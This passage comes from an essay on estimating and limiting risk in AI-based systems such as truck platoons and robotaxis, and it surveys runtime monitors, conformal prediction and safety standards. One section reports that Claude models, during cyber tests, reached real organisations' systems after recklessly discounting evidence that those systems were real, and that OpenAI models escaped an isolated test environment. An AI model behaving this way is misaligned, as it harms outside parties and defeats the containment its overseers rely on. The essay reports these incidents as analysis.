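People outside the company could not easily step in either. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer. The hotline and the remote workers were safeguards for when a car got stranded, but both became overloaded when many cars needed help.

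Waymo wrote that it had set up the confirmation requests during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. This supports Zanotti and colleagues' warning that some risks appear only when many people use a system. A trial with 20 cars could not have overwhelmed the remote workers, however long it lasted.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo can also tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars do not need to ask for help at traffic lights that are out. This should prevent the same backlog, but a wrong instruction would now reach every car.

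Other emergencies may have different effects. The Star's *After power outage, San Francisco wonders* (2025) reports concern that stopped robotaxis could hinder an evacuation after an earthquake. KQED, a local broadcaster, reports that Waymo's cars also caused a "traffic meltdown" during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. The mayor has asked the state to require proof that driverless cars are ready for large crowds and unusual traffic.

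### Agents whose possible actions nobody has listed

Engineers can list every wrong answer the sign reader could give, because it chooses from only 43 labels, but they cannot do this for a general-purpose agent that writes and runs its own programs. Zanotti and colleagues call large language models "multi-hazard" systems. The same model might misdiagnose a patient in one setting and lose money on the stock market in another, and people may also use it in ways its designers never considered.

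In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems during tests. The tests were exercises in breaking into the systems of invented companies. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. In one case, a model affected a company that it had not been trying to reach.

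Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an earlier account, says that a test with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". Anyone estimating the consequences from the design of the exercise would have expected no harm to outsiders, but the misconfiguration exposed outside organisations. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have limited the damage themselves.

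The models' behaviour also contributed to the incidents. Anthropic first described them as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It had already seen milder forms of both faults, but wrote that the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. The incidents show that a developer can know about a type of failure and still underestimate its consequences, though they are not evidence about cooperation because each involved one model working alone.

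### Limiting consequences by design

Designers may not need to predict the consequences if they can limit them. Yu and colleagues recommend reducing severity by giving the AI a smaller role, for example by using it to recognise objects but not to control the vehicle. Designers can also restrict speed, spacing, access and the number of units in service.

A limit on harm makes the probability of failure much less important. If no failure can cost more than C, and the probability of failure on each trip is p, then

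expected cost per trip ≤ p × C

Suppose a slow warehouse robot can do at most €50 of damage, and its makers want an expected cost of no more than five cents a trip. They need a failure probability of at most one in 1,000, which they can show with 3,000 failure-free trips. If a failure could cost €20 million, the same target would require a probability of at most one in 400 million and 1.2 billion failure-free trips. If the makers of the slow robot could accept a loss of €50 on every trip, they would not need to know the probability.

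The limit has to hold even when the learned component fails, and spacing in the platoon can meet this condition. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) derives the combinations of gap and speed that let a vehicle avoid a collision even if the one ahead brakes as hard as it can, and the conditions under which this guarantee extends to the whole platoon. The calculation does not use the probability of hard braking, so it covers a truck that brakes because its sign reader has misread an 80 sign as a 30.

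Suppose two trucks are travelling at 80 km/h. The front truck can brake at 7 metres per second squared. The rear truck can brake at only 5 and starts half a second later. It needs an extra 14 metres to stop because of its weaker brakes and 11 because of the delay, so a gap of 25 metres is just enough. If snow reduces the two braking rates to 3 and 2, the trucks need a gap of 52 metres. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) says that differences in tyre grip and brakes set the safety limit in practice, and that collisions can still happen in a string-stable platoon, in which braking does not build up along the line.

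The 25-metre gap therefore protects the platoon only on roads where the trucks can brake as well as the engineers assumed. The second truck also needs a reliable way to detect braking, such as radar, that does not depend on the failed camera component. The gap prevents a pile-up, but the third truck can still hit the crate. A lower speed would make that impact less severe, since halving the speed reduces its energy by three-quarters.

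Restricting access works in the same way for software agents. The platoon's dispatching agent might be able to propose journeys but unable to change brake settings or spend money. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Despite these high rates, the actions harmed nobody because the targets were simulated.

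But an agent may be able to get past a restriction, whereas a truck's software cannot change the laws of motion. According to Anthropic's earlier account, OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown weakness. How well a restriction holds therefore depends partly on the agent's abilities, and engineers may have to reassess it for each new model.

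Limits on harm also have to cover the fleet as a whole. Stopping when in doubt is a sensible way to limit the harm one car can do in a crash, but in San Francisco many cars stopped together and blocked the road. Staged release limits how many cars can do this at once, but that number rises with every expansion, and results from ten cars may not show how 800 will behave.

These measures can also remove the reason for using the system. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the AI's role is often infeasible when the system is meant to act on its own. The platoon's trucks would lose much of their fuel saving if they drove 52 metres apart.

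## Estimating risk while the system is running

The platoon needs a gap of 52 metres only when the road is slippery. If the trucks could measure the grip as they drove, they could follow at 25 metres on dry days and drop back when it snowed. Some researchers want to treat risk in general this way. The system would keep updating its risk estimate as it ran, instead of relying on one made before deployment, and would change its behaviour as the risk rose or fell. In *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026) surveyed 186 studies of computer-controlled physical systems and found runtime monitoring among the main ways of dealing with uncertainty.

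Risk is easier to estimate on the road in one respect, because a platoon has only one line-up of trucks and one kind of weather at a time. During design, engineers have to allow for 7,962,624 line-ups and every kind of weather.

### Certificates with conditions

Schneider and Trapp developed the conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, for machines that will meet unknown partners. It contains several guarantees, each with its own conditions. Some conditions are demands, which are guarantees that another machine has to provide. Others require runtime evidence, meaning any check during operation that gives a yes-or-no result, such as whether the temperature is above freezing.

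The fourth truck's certificate might contain these three guarantees for driving at 80 km/h:

| Guarantee | Demand on the truck ahead | Runtime evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe at 25 metres | Never brakes harder than 7 metres per second squared | Dry road, own brakes passed today's check |
| Safe at 52 metres | Never brakes harder than 3 on snow | Own brakes can still manage 2 |
| Safe at 61 metres | None, even if it stops dead | Dry road, own radar and brakes working |

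*WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) explains how such a certificate is made. The maker has to prove that each guarantee holds whenever its conditions do, and independent experts or an authorised body check the argument by hand. The certificate then goes into the truck in machine-readable form. When trucks meet, their software matches each truck's demands with the others' guarantees. If a safe combination exists, monitors start to collect the evidence, according to *Overture*, Fraunhofer IESE's introduction to the method. If the third truck stops sending its braking limit, the fourth truck loses its first two guarantees and has to drop back to 61 metres.

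*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) points out that one system actively directs the others in this kind of cooperation, which does not arise by chance. In the platoon, the directing system would probably be the lead truck.

Conditional certificates address much of premise 4, because they provide the kind of agreed interface that reduces millions of line-ups to 24 cases. They would not cover a hazard missing from the agreed guarantees, such as the car behind the platoon. They also help less with learned components, because a guarantee such as "reads speed limits correctly" needs evidence before the truck leaves the factory, and the maker still doesn't know the sign reader's failure rate.

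### A safety model in every machine

Kabir and Papadopoulos object that conditional certificates suit only configurations that someone foresaw. In their framework, each machine carries a software agent with a model of how the machine can fail. An event monitor checks the sensor data for signs of trouble, and diagnostic software identifies the cause. The agent combines this diagnosis with reports from the agents on partner machines. It then recommends actions to its own machine and sends the other agents its state, guarantees and demands.

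In their factory cell of three robots that drill, insert and tighten, each robot's agent reports which of its three tools work, so a robot can be in any of eight states. A model of the whole cell compares these reports with the current jobs and gives one of three results:

- S1: the current arrangement works.
- S2: the current arrangement does not work, but another one would, so the robots must swap jobs.
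- S3: no arrangement works, so the cell must stop.

Kabir and Papadopoulos report six tests of the model, all on hypothetical cases. In one, the first and third robots could only tighten, and the second could drill and insert but not do both at once, so the model correctly returned S3. Three robots with eight states each and six ways of sharing out the jobs make only 3,072 cases, so an engineer could use a computer to check them all almost instantly.

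The cell is an easy case because whether it can do its job depends on nine yes-or-no facts, and a broken drill is fairly easy to detect. When the sign reader misreads an 80 as a 30, nothing has broken and the output looks normal. To include the sign reader in such a model, engineers need a way to judge, during operation, whether to trust its latest label.

### The Hull platooning study

*A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems*, by Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues, models a platoon of two vehicles in which the following vehicle must keep a safe distance and obey a fixed speed limit. It replaces the yes-or-no logic of conditional certificates with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that feed into it. When sensors supply some of the values, the software updates the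 probabilities of the rest.

Arshadizadeh and colleagues, at the University of Hull, took the speed limit from a sign reader instead and added a monitor based on a method called SafeML. They trained the sign reader on 80 per cent of a collection of more than 50,000 pictures. In operation, the system processes each new picture in four steps:

1. The sign reader labels the picture, for example as a 60.
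2. SafeML compares the picture's red, green and blue values with those of the training pictures that carry this label. It measures their Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the values would have to shift to turn one collection into the other. If the training values were 100, 120 and 140 and the new ones 20, 40 and 60, the distance would be 80.
3. A statistical test estimates how often random samples of the training pictures would lie at least this far from the full set. If the result is 1 per cent or less for any colour, SafeML flags the picture as unreliable.
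4. The Bayesian network combines the flag with the speed, the gap and the quality of the sensor data. It gives a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to a fallback state in which the vehicle stops relying on the sign reader and uses basic adaptive cruise control.

In one case, the sign reader mistook a 30 sign for a 60 while the vehicle was travelling at 40. Speed, gap and sensors all looked normal, but the monitor's flag raised the probability of the fallback state to 54.08 per cent. Without the monitor, "fully safe" would have been the most probable state. The table gives the main results.

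| Flag | Speed compared with the limit as read | Fully safe | Elevated risk | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or no monitor | Within it | 42.5% | 15.1% | 4.1% |
| None, or no monitor | Above it | 10.2% | 31.8% | 4.0% |
| Raised | Within it | 2.4% | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Raised | Above it | 3.0% | 17.6% | 42.5% |

The study reports ten cases with the monitor on. The monitor flagged eight, of which six were misreadings and two were false alarms. The results list the other two as correct readings, but the discussion describes them as errors that the monitor missed. The monitor therefore caught either all six misreadings or six of eight. Even if it caught all six, the sample is so small that it could still miss up to 39 per cent of misreadings in general.

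Arshadizadeh and colleagues ran their experiments in simulation and concentrated on pictures that the reader had misread, so the results do not show how often the monitor would flag ordinary pictures. It could flag them often, because a single photograph usually has a narrower range of colours than thousands of photographs pooled together. The researchers call a false alarm non-disruptive, but they did not measure the disruption.

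The paper also gives no source for the conditional probabilities in the Bayesian network's tables. If the researchers chose them by judgement, the 54.08 per cent figure is much less precise than it looks. It also can't be the probability that the sign was misread, since a correctly read sign received the same figure.

Engineers could obtain that probability by counting. Suppose the reader misreads 1 per cent of signs, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of misreadings and 5 per cent of correct readings. Then

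P(misread, given a flag) = (0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.15

If snow raised the share of misreadings to 20 per cent and the monitor performed as before, the same flag would mean an 82 per cent chance of a misreading. Interpreting the flag therefore requires a rough estimate of how often the reader fails in the current conditions.

### A separate estimate for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate how often a component fails in each situation. While a component runs in shadow mode, software can count its successes and failures. After r successes in n trials in one situation, the estimated probability of success is

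(r + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

and the uncertainty is 2 ÷ (n + 2). With no data, the estimate is one half and the uncertainty is 1. After a single failure, the estimate is one third, whereas a simple percentage would be zero.

Herd and colleagues first tried this on an invented component in eight situations, each a combination of rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night. Over 5,000 simulated trials, the estimates approached the true failure rates, and the uncertainty stayed larger in the rarer situations. The test mainly confirms the arithmetic, because the true rates never changed and the situation was always known. When the situation is unclear, the method divides each result among the possible situations according to their probability. If rain is 80 per cent likely, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of one in dry weather.

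They then tested a current object detector on real road photographs. It found about 65 per cent of the people in them, both overall and in clear daylight, and 58 per cent on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found five of 22 people, which gives an estimate of 25 per cent. If the 22 cases are independent, the true share could plausibly be from 8 to 45 per cent, but even 45 per cent is far below the overall figure. An operator who saw only the overall figure would have no reason to keep the vehicles off the road in fog.

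Separate estimates for each situation let the platoon recalculate its risk when the forecast changes, which it could not do with a single average. But they need more data. A situation that makes up 1 per cent of driving takes 100 times as long to test as driving in general, and each feature that engineers add multiplies the number of situations. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot account for situations nobody has listed. It also covers only one component at a time, and they leave combinations of components to future work.

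Someone or something also has to determine whether each output was right. A truck could compare its first reading of a sign with a later one from closer up, but if snow covers half the sign, both readings may be wrong.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a single label with a set of labels that contains the right one with a probability the engineers choose in advance, say 99 per cent. They take 999 labelled pictures not used in training and give each one an error score, such as 1 minus the sign reader's confidence in the right label. The 990th-lowest score becomes the threshold. For a new picture, the set includes every label whose score would be no higher than the threshold. A clean sign might produce only "80", while a snowy one might produce "30 or 80".

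If the new picture comes from the same mix as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has a 99 per cent chance of being among the lowest 990. This guarantee, like Hoeffding's inequality, also applies to an opaque component.

The guarantee is an average over all pictures. Suppose 1 per cent of signs are snowy, and the sets contain the right label for 99.9 per cent of clean signs but only 10 per cent of snowy ones. The average is still 99 per cent. If 20 per cent of signs are snowy the following week, it becomes

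0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82

The guarantee no longer holds because distribution shift has broken its one assumption. Engineers can correct the threshold if they know how the mix has changed, or they can set a separate threshold for snow. Some versions adjust the threshold during operation, but they need the correct answer soon after each prediction.

A 99 per cent guarantee is also weak by the standards of the safety integrity levels. The engineers would need about 100 million labelled pictures to set a useful threshold for an error probability of one in 100 million. The truck also still has to choose a speed when the set contains both 30 and 80.

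### A simple checker beside the learned component

Engineers can also pair a learned component with a simpler, verified one that takes over when necessary, a design called Simplex. Bansal and colleagues' Synergistic Simplex applies this design to obstacle detection. Its verified component uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. At distance x, it is certain to detect any obstacle at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. It may not detect low obstacles until they are close, so the vehicle can be sure of stopping in time only up to a certain speed.

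An earlier version, Perception Simplex, brought the vehicle to a full stop even for some obstacles in the next lane. In the new design, the checker uses the lane markings detected by the learned system and only eases off the throttle for such obstacles. The checker can also send an obstacle's position back to the learned system, which may then find a way around it.

Bansal and colleagues simulated obstacles that the learned system had missed. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's own lane, the learned system without a checker crashed in all ten runs, while neither version with a checker crashed. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the earlier version with a checker completed one of ten routes and the new version completed seven. In a separate simulator, vehicles that received the obstacle's position completed 29 of 39 routes.

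Safety standards normally forbid a checker from using unverified information from a learned component. Bansal and colleagues prove that a checker can use lane markings from such a component if the markings are correct and do not influence the obstacle detector. They rule out feeding the detector and the checker from the same image-processing step, because one fault could then make both fail.

However, this kind of independence means only that neither output feeds into the other. In the main simulation, both outputs came from one network using the same sensors, so heavy snow could still make both wrong at once. The guarantee does not cover that case, in which the new design is riskier than the earlier one. If every fault had an even chance of spreading at each step, the vehicle would fail 75 per cent of the time without a checker, 50 per cent with the earlier design and 62.5 per cent with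 the new one.

The proof also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away. The assumption about obstacles suits a crate on the road but not a platoon. A checker that treated the truck ahead as stationary would require a gap of 61 metres at 80 km/h on a dry road, which is more than the platoon's gap in snow. The checker also would not prevent braking for no reason, because braking is the action it treats as safe. It would reduce q in the platoon's collision sum but leave c unchanged.

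### Overriding several vehicles at once

An action that is safe for one vehicle can also endanger another. *COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a roadside computer that oversees several vehicles. The vehicles send it their planned paths, and it predicts the next three seconds of traffic. It flags vehicles that are about to collide or pass a stop signal, and those that are stuck, including groups in which each vehicle is waiting for another. It then chooses new paths for all the flagged vehicles so that the paths don't conflict. If it finds no such combination, the flagged vehicles brake.

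Wang and colleagues tested CoSafe in simulation with seven driving systems on 46 routes. Safety violations fell 87.8 per cent, from 492 to 60. In a test that mixed three driving systems on the same roads, violations fell from 79 to 17, so the method does not depend on identical vehicles.

The comparisons with uncoordinated overrides are the most relevant to premise 4. For three of the driving systems, the researchers also tested an earlier method that overrides each vehicle separately. It reduced collisions from 296 to 61 but increased deadlocks from 14 to 40, while CoSafe reduced collisions to 20 and deadlocks to 8. When the researchers changed CoSafe so that each flagged vehicle took its own best path, one driving system had 82 collisions, compared with 2 under the unchanged CoSafe and 21 with no safety layer. Tests of one vehicle at a time would not have revealed the added deadlocks or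 collisions.

Unlike the lidar checker, CoSafe is partly learned. Neural networks combine the vehicles' views, predict how traffic will move and propose the new paths, so engineers face the same questions about the safety layer as about the vehicles. On average, it intervened before about 94 per cent of the violations that would otherwise have occurred, and about one intervention in six was unnecessary. When messages arrived half a second late, violations by one driving system rose from 3 to 12, compared with 34 without CoSafe. The vehicles also have to follow the roadside computer's instructions, and rival truck makers would have to agree to this.

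### When a warning does not help

Monitors like SafeML look for unfamiliar inputs, but a system can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one. For example, a clean 80 sign for the exit lane looks just like the training pictures, so SafeML is unlikely to flag it, even though the truck should ignore it. If people mislabelled some of the training pictures, a monitor that compares inputs with those same pictures would treat the resulting errors as normal. A checker with a different sensor avoids some of the blind spots that the monitor shares with the model, but it can miss other things, such as low obstacles far ahead.

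Engineers also need evidence of the monitor's miss rate. Suppose the sign reader makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours. A monitor that catches 94 per cent of these mistakes would reduce the rate to about one in 170,000 hours. To reach one in 100 million hours, the monitor could miss only one mistake in 10,000, and testers would have to see it catch about 30,000 in a row to confirm this. At the reader's natural rate of mistakes, that would take 300 million hours, as long as testing the whole platoon directly. Engineers can save time by creating mistakes artificially, as Bansal and colleagues did, but real mistakes may be harder to catch.

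Even a correct warning is useful only if the system has a safe fallback and enough time to reach it. If a truck drives 5 km/h slower than the one ahead, it needs about 19 seconds to widen the gap from 25 to 52 metres. The last of the five trucks has to drop back 108 metres relative to the leader, which would take 78 seconds at the same difference in speed. A forecast could give that much notice of snow, but the sign reader can be right on one picture and wrong on the next.

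## Deciding when the numbers are weak

A haulage firm may have to decide whether to run platoons before anyone can give it a reliable crash probability. Suppose platooning would save the firm €2 million a year and a serious crash would cost €20 million. After tests and simulations, the firm's engineers know only that the chance of a serious crash in any year is between 1 and 30 per cent. For simplicity, assume there is at most one serious crash a year.

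The expected loss is then between €0.2 million and €6 million a year. Platooning breaks even when the expected loss equals the saving, which happens at a probability of

€2 million ÷ €20 million = 10 per cent

At 1 per cent the firm gains €1.8 million a year on average, and at 30 per cent it loses €4 million.

### Three decision rules

To maximise expected value, the firm needs a single probability, but two common ways to represent ignorance lead to opposite decisions here. If the firm treats every value from 1 to 30 per cent as equally likely, the average is 15.5 per cent and platooning loses €1.1 million a year. It might instead treat each doubling as equally likely, so that the true figure is as likely to be between 1 and 2 per cent as between 10 and 20. The average is then 8.5 per cent and platooning gains €0.3 million a year.

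A worst-case rule avoids this problem by using the highest probability in the range, so the firm rejects platooning. A stricter version uses the worst outcome instead of the worst probability. It would reject platooning even at 1 per cent, because a crash could still happen, but it would also reject ordinary lorries for the same reason.

A common precautionary rule puts the burden of proof on the firm, which may not run platoons until it has good evidence that the probability is below 10 per cent. For now, this leads to the same decision as the worst-case rule.

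| Rule | Crash probability | Average result per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, all values equally likely | 15.5% | €1.1 million loss | Reject |
| Expected value, all doublings equally likely | 8.5% | €0.3 million gain | Accept |
| Worst case | 30% | €4 million loss | Reject |
| Precaution | Firm must show it is below 10% | Not needed | Wait |

The break-even point also depends on whose losses count. Other road users would share the danger but get little of the saving, so a regulator might insist on a probability far below 10 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster, although Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year.

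### Evidence that would change the decision

Under every rule in the table, the firm would run platoons if new evidence narrowed the range to between 1 and 9 per cent, but not if it narrowed the range to between 12 and 30 per cent. Assuming each doubling of the probability is equally likely, knowing the exact probability would be worth about €530,000 a year to the firm, because it could then run platoons only if the probability was below 10 per cent.

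Crash-free years would lower the firm's estimate slowly. If it starts by treating all values of the yearly crash probability as equally likely, eight years without a crash would bring the average down to 10 per cent. It would need 29 to show with 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below 10 per cent. The trucks and their software would also have to stay the same throughout.

The firm could settle the question much sooner by changing the design. Suppose a longer gap and a lower speed reduce the saving to €1.6 million but limit the cost of a crash to €5 million. The break-even probability then rises to 32 per cent, which is above the top of the engineers' range. If the limit on cost is reliable, the firm can accept platooning under any rule in the table without learning more about the probability.

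### Keeping probabilities and stating confidence in them

Some researchers would keep using probabilities and state openly how much they doubt them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisit their 1993 paper on the limits of testing and now put more emphasis on confidence, which they also treat as a probability. The platoon's engineers would report both a claim, such as "the yearly crash probability is below 10 per cent", and their confidence in it.

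Littlewood and Strigini consider it "a benefit, not a defect" if such a report shows weak grounds for confidence before deployment. Society can then refuse the system or accept a less demanding target, at least early in its service life. They would rather have an open political decision about acceptable risk than technical evidence stretched beyond what it can prove. They also found that targets were getting stricter without matching progress in checking them. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, while that of a reactor proposed about 20 years later needed 10⁻⁹.

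Confidence figures do not remove the problem in the haulage example, because they still depend on what the engineers assume. If they assume that every doubling of the crash probability is equally likely, they would be 68 per cent confident that it is below 10 per cent. If they assume that all values are equally likely, they would be only 31 per cent confident. But the firm could at least see what the engineers disagree about and look for evidence on it.

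Engineers can also use a rough number to direct effort to the right part of a system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives an example that could apply to a truck. Suppose a collision follows if the camera software and a back-up radar brake both fail, or if a shared brake valve fails. The radar brake fails once in 100 emergencies and the valve once in 100,000. If engineers assume that the software almost never fails, the valve looks like the main problem. But if the software also fails once in 100 emergencies, independently of the radar brake, both fail together once in 10,000, ten times as often as the valve. An estimate of the software's failure rate within a factor of ten would be enough to show this. Ashmore accepts that such estimates are not practical for all software.

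*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to general-purpose AI. It extends a method that engineers developed for nuclear power and spaceflight. Assessors describe a path from a feature of the AI system to a harm, break it into steps and estimate the probability of each step, given the ones before. They then place the whole path in one of nine likelihood bands and one of six severity levels, and record their evidence and assumptions. If team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest well-justified estimate.

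For the platoon, the steps might be that a truck brakes hard for no reason, the next truck fails to stop in time, and the crash is serious. If each estimate could be off by a factor of two, their product could be off by a factor of eight in either direction. The broad bands allow for this, but they can be too broad for a close decision. The highest band runs from even odds to about one in ten, which puts the firm's break-even point almost exactly at its edge.

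Keeping the highest estimate also makes the result deliberately cautious. That makes sense for finding the worst dangers, but it would bias a comparison with the €2 million saving. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are subjective, hard to validate and not perfectly reproducible, but they prefer them to unexamined intuition. They argue that a lack of precise data calls for more precaution when the stakes are high. When they published the method, the spreadsheet for applying it was still in early user testing.

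### When there is no meaningful probability

Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, in a chapter of Steffen's collection *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality* (2025), argue that some uncertainty about AI cannot be meaningfully quantified. Under what they call severe uncertainty, people may be able to list the possible outcomes but have no grounds for assigning probabilities to them. They accept ranges such as 1 to 30 per cent as a way to express uncertainty that people can quantify.

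Zanotti and colleagues' main example is general-purpose AI. Once a model can write programs, its makers can easily foresee that somebody will try to write malware with it. But they do not see how anyone could give this a probability before large-scale release. The makers also cannot tell how many people the model will affect or how vulnerable they will be, because its uses are so open-ended.

By this account, different parts of the platoon need different treatment. The sign reader has one task and 43 possible answers, so it makes sense to give a range for its error rate, even a wide one. The dispatching agent is built on a general-purpose language model and is more likely to be a case of severe uncertainty. If its makers could say only that the probability of a serious failure was between 0 and 100 per cent, expected value would give no guidance and a worst-case rule would forbid almost everything.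 The chapter does not offer another rule. A sensible response would be to restrict what the agent can do, which limits the harm without requiring a probability.

Other critics object to failure rates even for conventional software. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, say that the usual models wrongly assume the same chance of success on every run. They describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for about 35,000 hours before failing on 29 February 2020. Another program stores its run count in a variable that can't hold a number above 65,535, so it works 65,535 times and fails on the next run.

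Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples are not evidence against the statistical model because they break the conditions it requires. Littlewood and Strigini, in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, also defend probabilistic evaluation. Ladkin's reply seems logically right, since a test that never includes 29 February does not represent a leap year. But the warning still applies in practice, because engineers may not know which conditions their test has left out.

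The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In a 2015 mailing-list exchange, Tudor accepted that a program's environment is almost certainly random but denied that the program itself has a reliability. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, suggested speaking of the reliability of software in its environment. That wording suits the sign reader, whose failure rate changes with the road and the weather.

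Daniels and Tudor would replace failure rates with better requirements and mathematical proof that the software meets them. The proposal is strong for a braking controller but weak for the sign reader, because the sign reader has no full specification. So most of their remedy does not apply to the platoon, although their criticism of the statistics does.

### Safety arguments and staged release

Engineers can also treat numbers as one kind of evidence in a larger argument, called an assurance case. It starts with a main claim, such as "the platoon is safe enough on this motorway in dry weather", and divides it into smaller claims that tests, proofs or operating records can support. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach and advise designers to depend on learned components as little as possible by surrounding them with simpler systems that limit the damage. They acknowledge that these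 surrounding systems sometimes need machine learning too, for example to recognise other vehicles.

They also show how prior confidence can support a staged release. If engineers are 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, and it then runs for *n* hours without a failure, they can expect it to run for about another 10*n* hours without one. If the platoon completes 10,000 test hours without a failure, the makers could then release 50 platoons for 2,000 hours each, or 100,000 hours in total. If those hours are also free of failures, they could release ten times as many platoons the following year.

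The first users take a greater risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical if the risk is tolerable from the start. They report that Koopman rejects this kind of staged release if it rests only on tests and experience, but accepts it if the engineers have justified confidence beforehand. The platoon's engineers would find that condition hard to meet, because the sign reader is already known to make mistakes, so nobody could be 95 per cent confident that it has no faults. The reasoning suits a simple radar brake better, but the makers would still need to reassess it after each software update.

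Safety arguments also have weaknesses. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that people who want a favourable conclusion may define the conditions of use too narrowly, and that one false claim can undermine the whole case. If the platoon's case covers only dry roads, it might look sound but leave out what happens when it starts snowing mid-journey.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and that an outside supplier may update a model without the system owner's control. A safety case for the dispatching agent could therefore go out of date even if the platoon's makers had changed nothing. The paper proposes templates for updating such cases using test results and field data alongside expert judgement and formal proof.

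Researchers disagree about whether to combine the evidence into one figure. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* advises against a single confidence score because a proof, a simulation and a field record differ in strength. Littlewood and Strigini think probabilities allow a unified treatment of different doubts. Earlier research also identified effort as a barrier to using quantitative methods, so *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) compares how much effort three of them require. The haulage firm must still answer yes or no, and if the evidence isn't combined explicitly, someone will combine it by intuition.

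### What current standards require

Standards for road vehicles mix numerical targets with argument. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as the sign reader's mistake with a snowy sign. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Makers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level. They must also search for unknown ones until they have good reason to think the remaining risk is acceptable.

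Under the standard, makers choose and justify their own acceptance criterion, such as causing no more crashes than human drivers, rather than meeting one failure rate set for all vehicles. From this criterion they derive a testing target, which might be a number of hours without a hazardous event. The usual limits of testing make a strict target hard to demonstrate for unknown scenarios. Bloomfield and Rushby note that critics want to supplement huge but incomplete trials with formal methods, which can in principle examine every case within a defined context.

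ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives more specific guidance on AI in road vehicles. Under it, makers derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data throughout its life, analyse its errors, present an assurance argument and plan how to monitor the component after release. The acceptable error rate depends on the component's role in the vehicle. Both documents are mainly about one maker's product, so all five truck makers could follow them without anyone making a safety argument for the platoon as a whole.

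In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The guidance covers models that do not change after approval. Applicants must define the operational domain, show that their data represent it, and provide quantifiable bounds on how well the model generalises. Like other statistical guarantees, these bounds depend on the data matching the conditions of use. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for AI as a step towards formal rules.

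### Causal models and repeated review

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) aims to bring assurance for autonomous systems closer to the level achieved for conventional safety-critical systems. It recommends causal models of the system and its environment, which engineers could use to check whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent.

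A simple causal model of the platoon would include two effects of snow. It covers signs, which makes dangerous braking more likely, and it reduces grip, which makes a collision more likely once a truck brakes. Suppose it snows during 1 per cent of driving hours, with these invented figures:

| Weather | Dangerous braking per hour | Chance that it causes a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
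| No snow | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If engineers average each column over all driving hours and multiply the results, they get about one collision in 25 million hours. The rate is about one in a million hours when they calculate it separately for each kind of weather and then combine the results. The first method underestimates the rate by a factor of 25 because it ignores weather as a common cause. The model would also help engineers remember that a requirement for reading snowy signs needs a matching requirement for stopping distance.

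A causal model contains only the causes that somebody has included, so it may be incomplete. Burton and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will always remain, so they recommend that engineers keep reviewing the argument and be open about its weak points. For the platoon, this could mean reopening the case whenever a truck brakes for a reason missing from the model.

### Do safety arguments prevent accidents?

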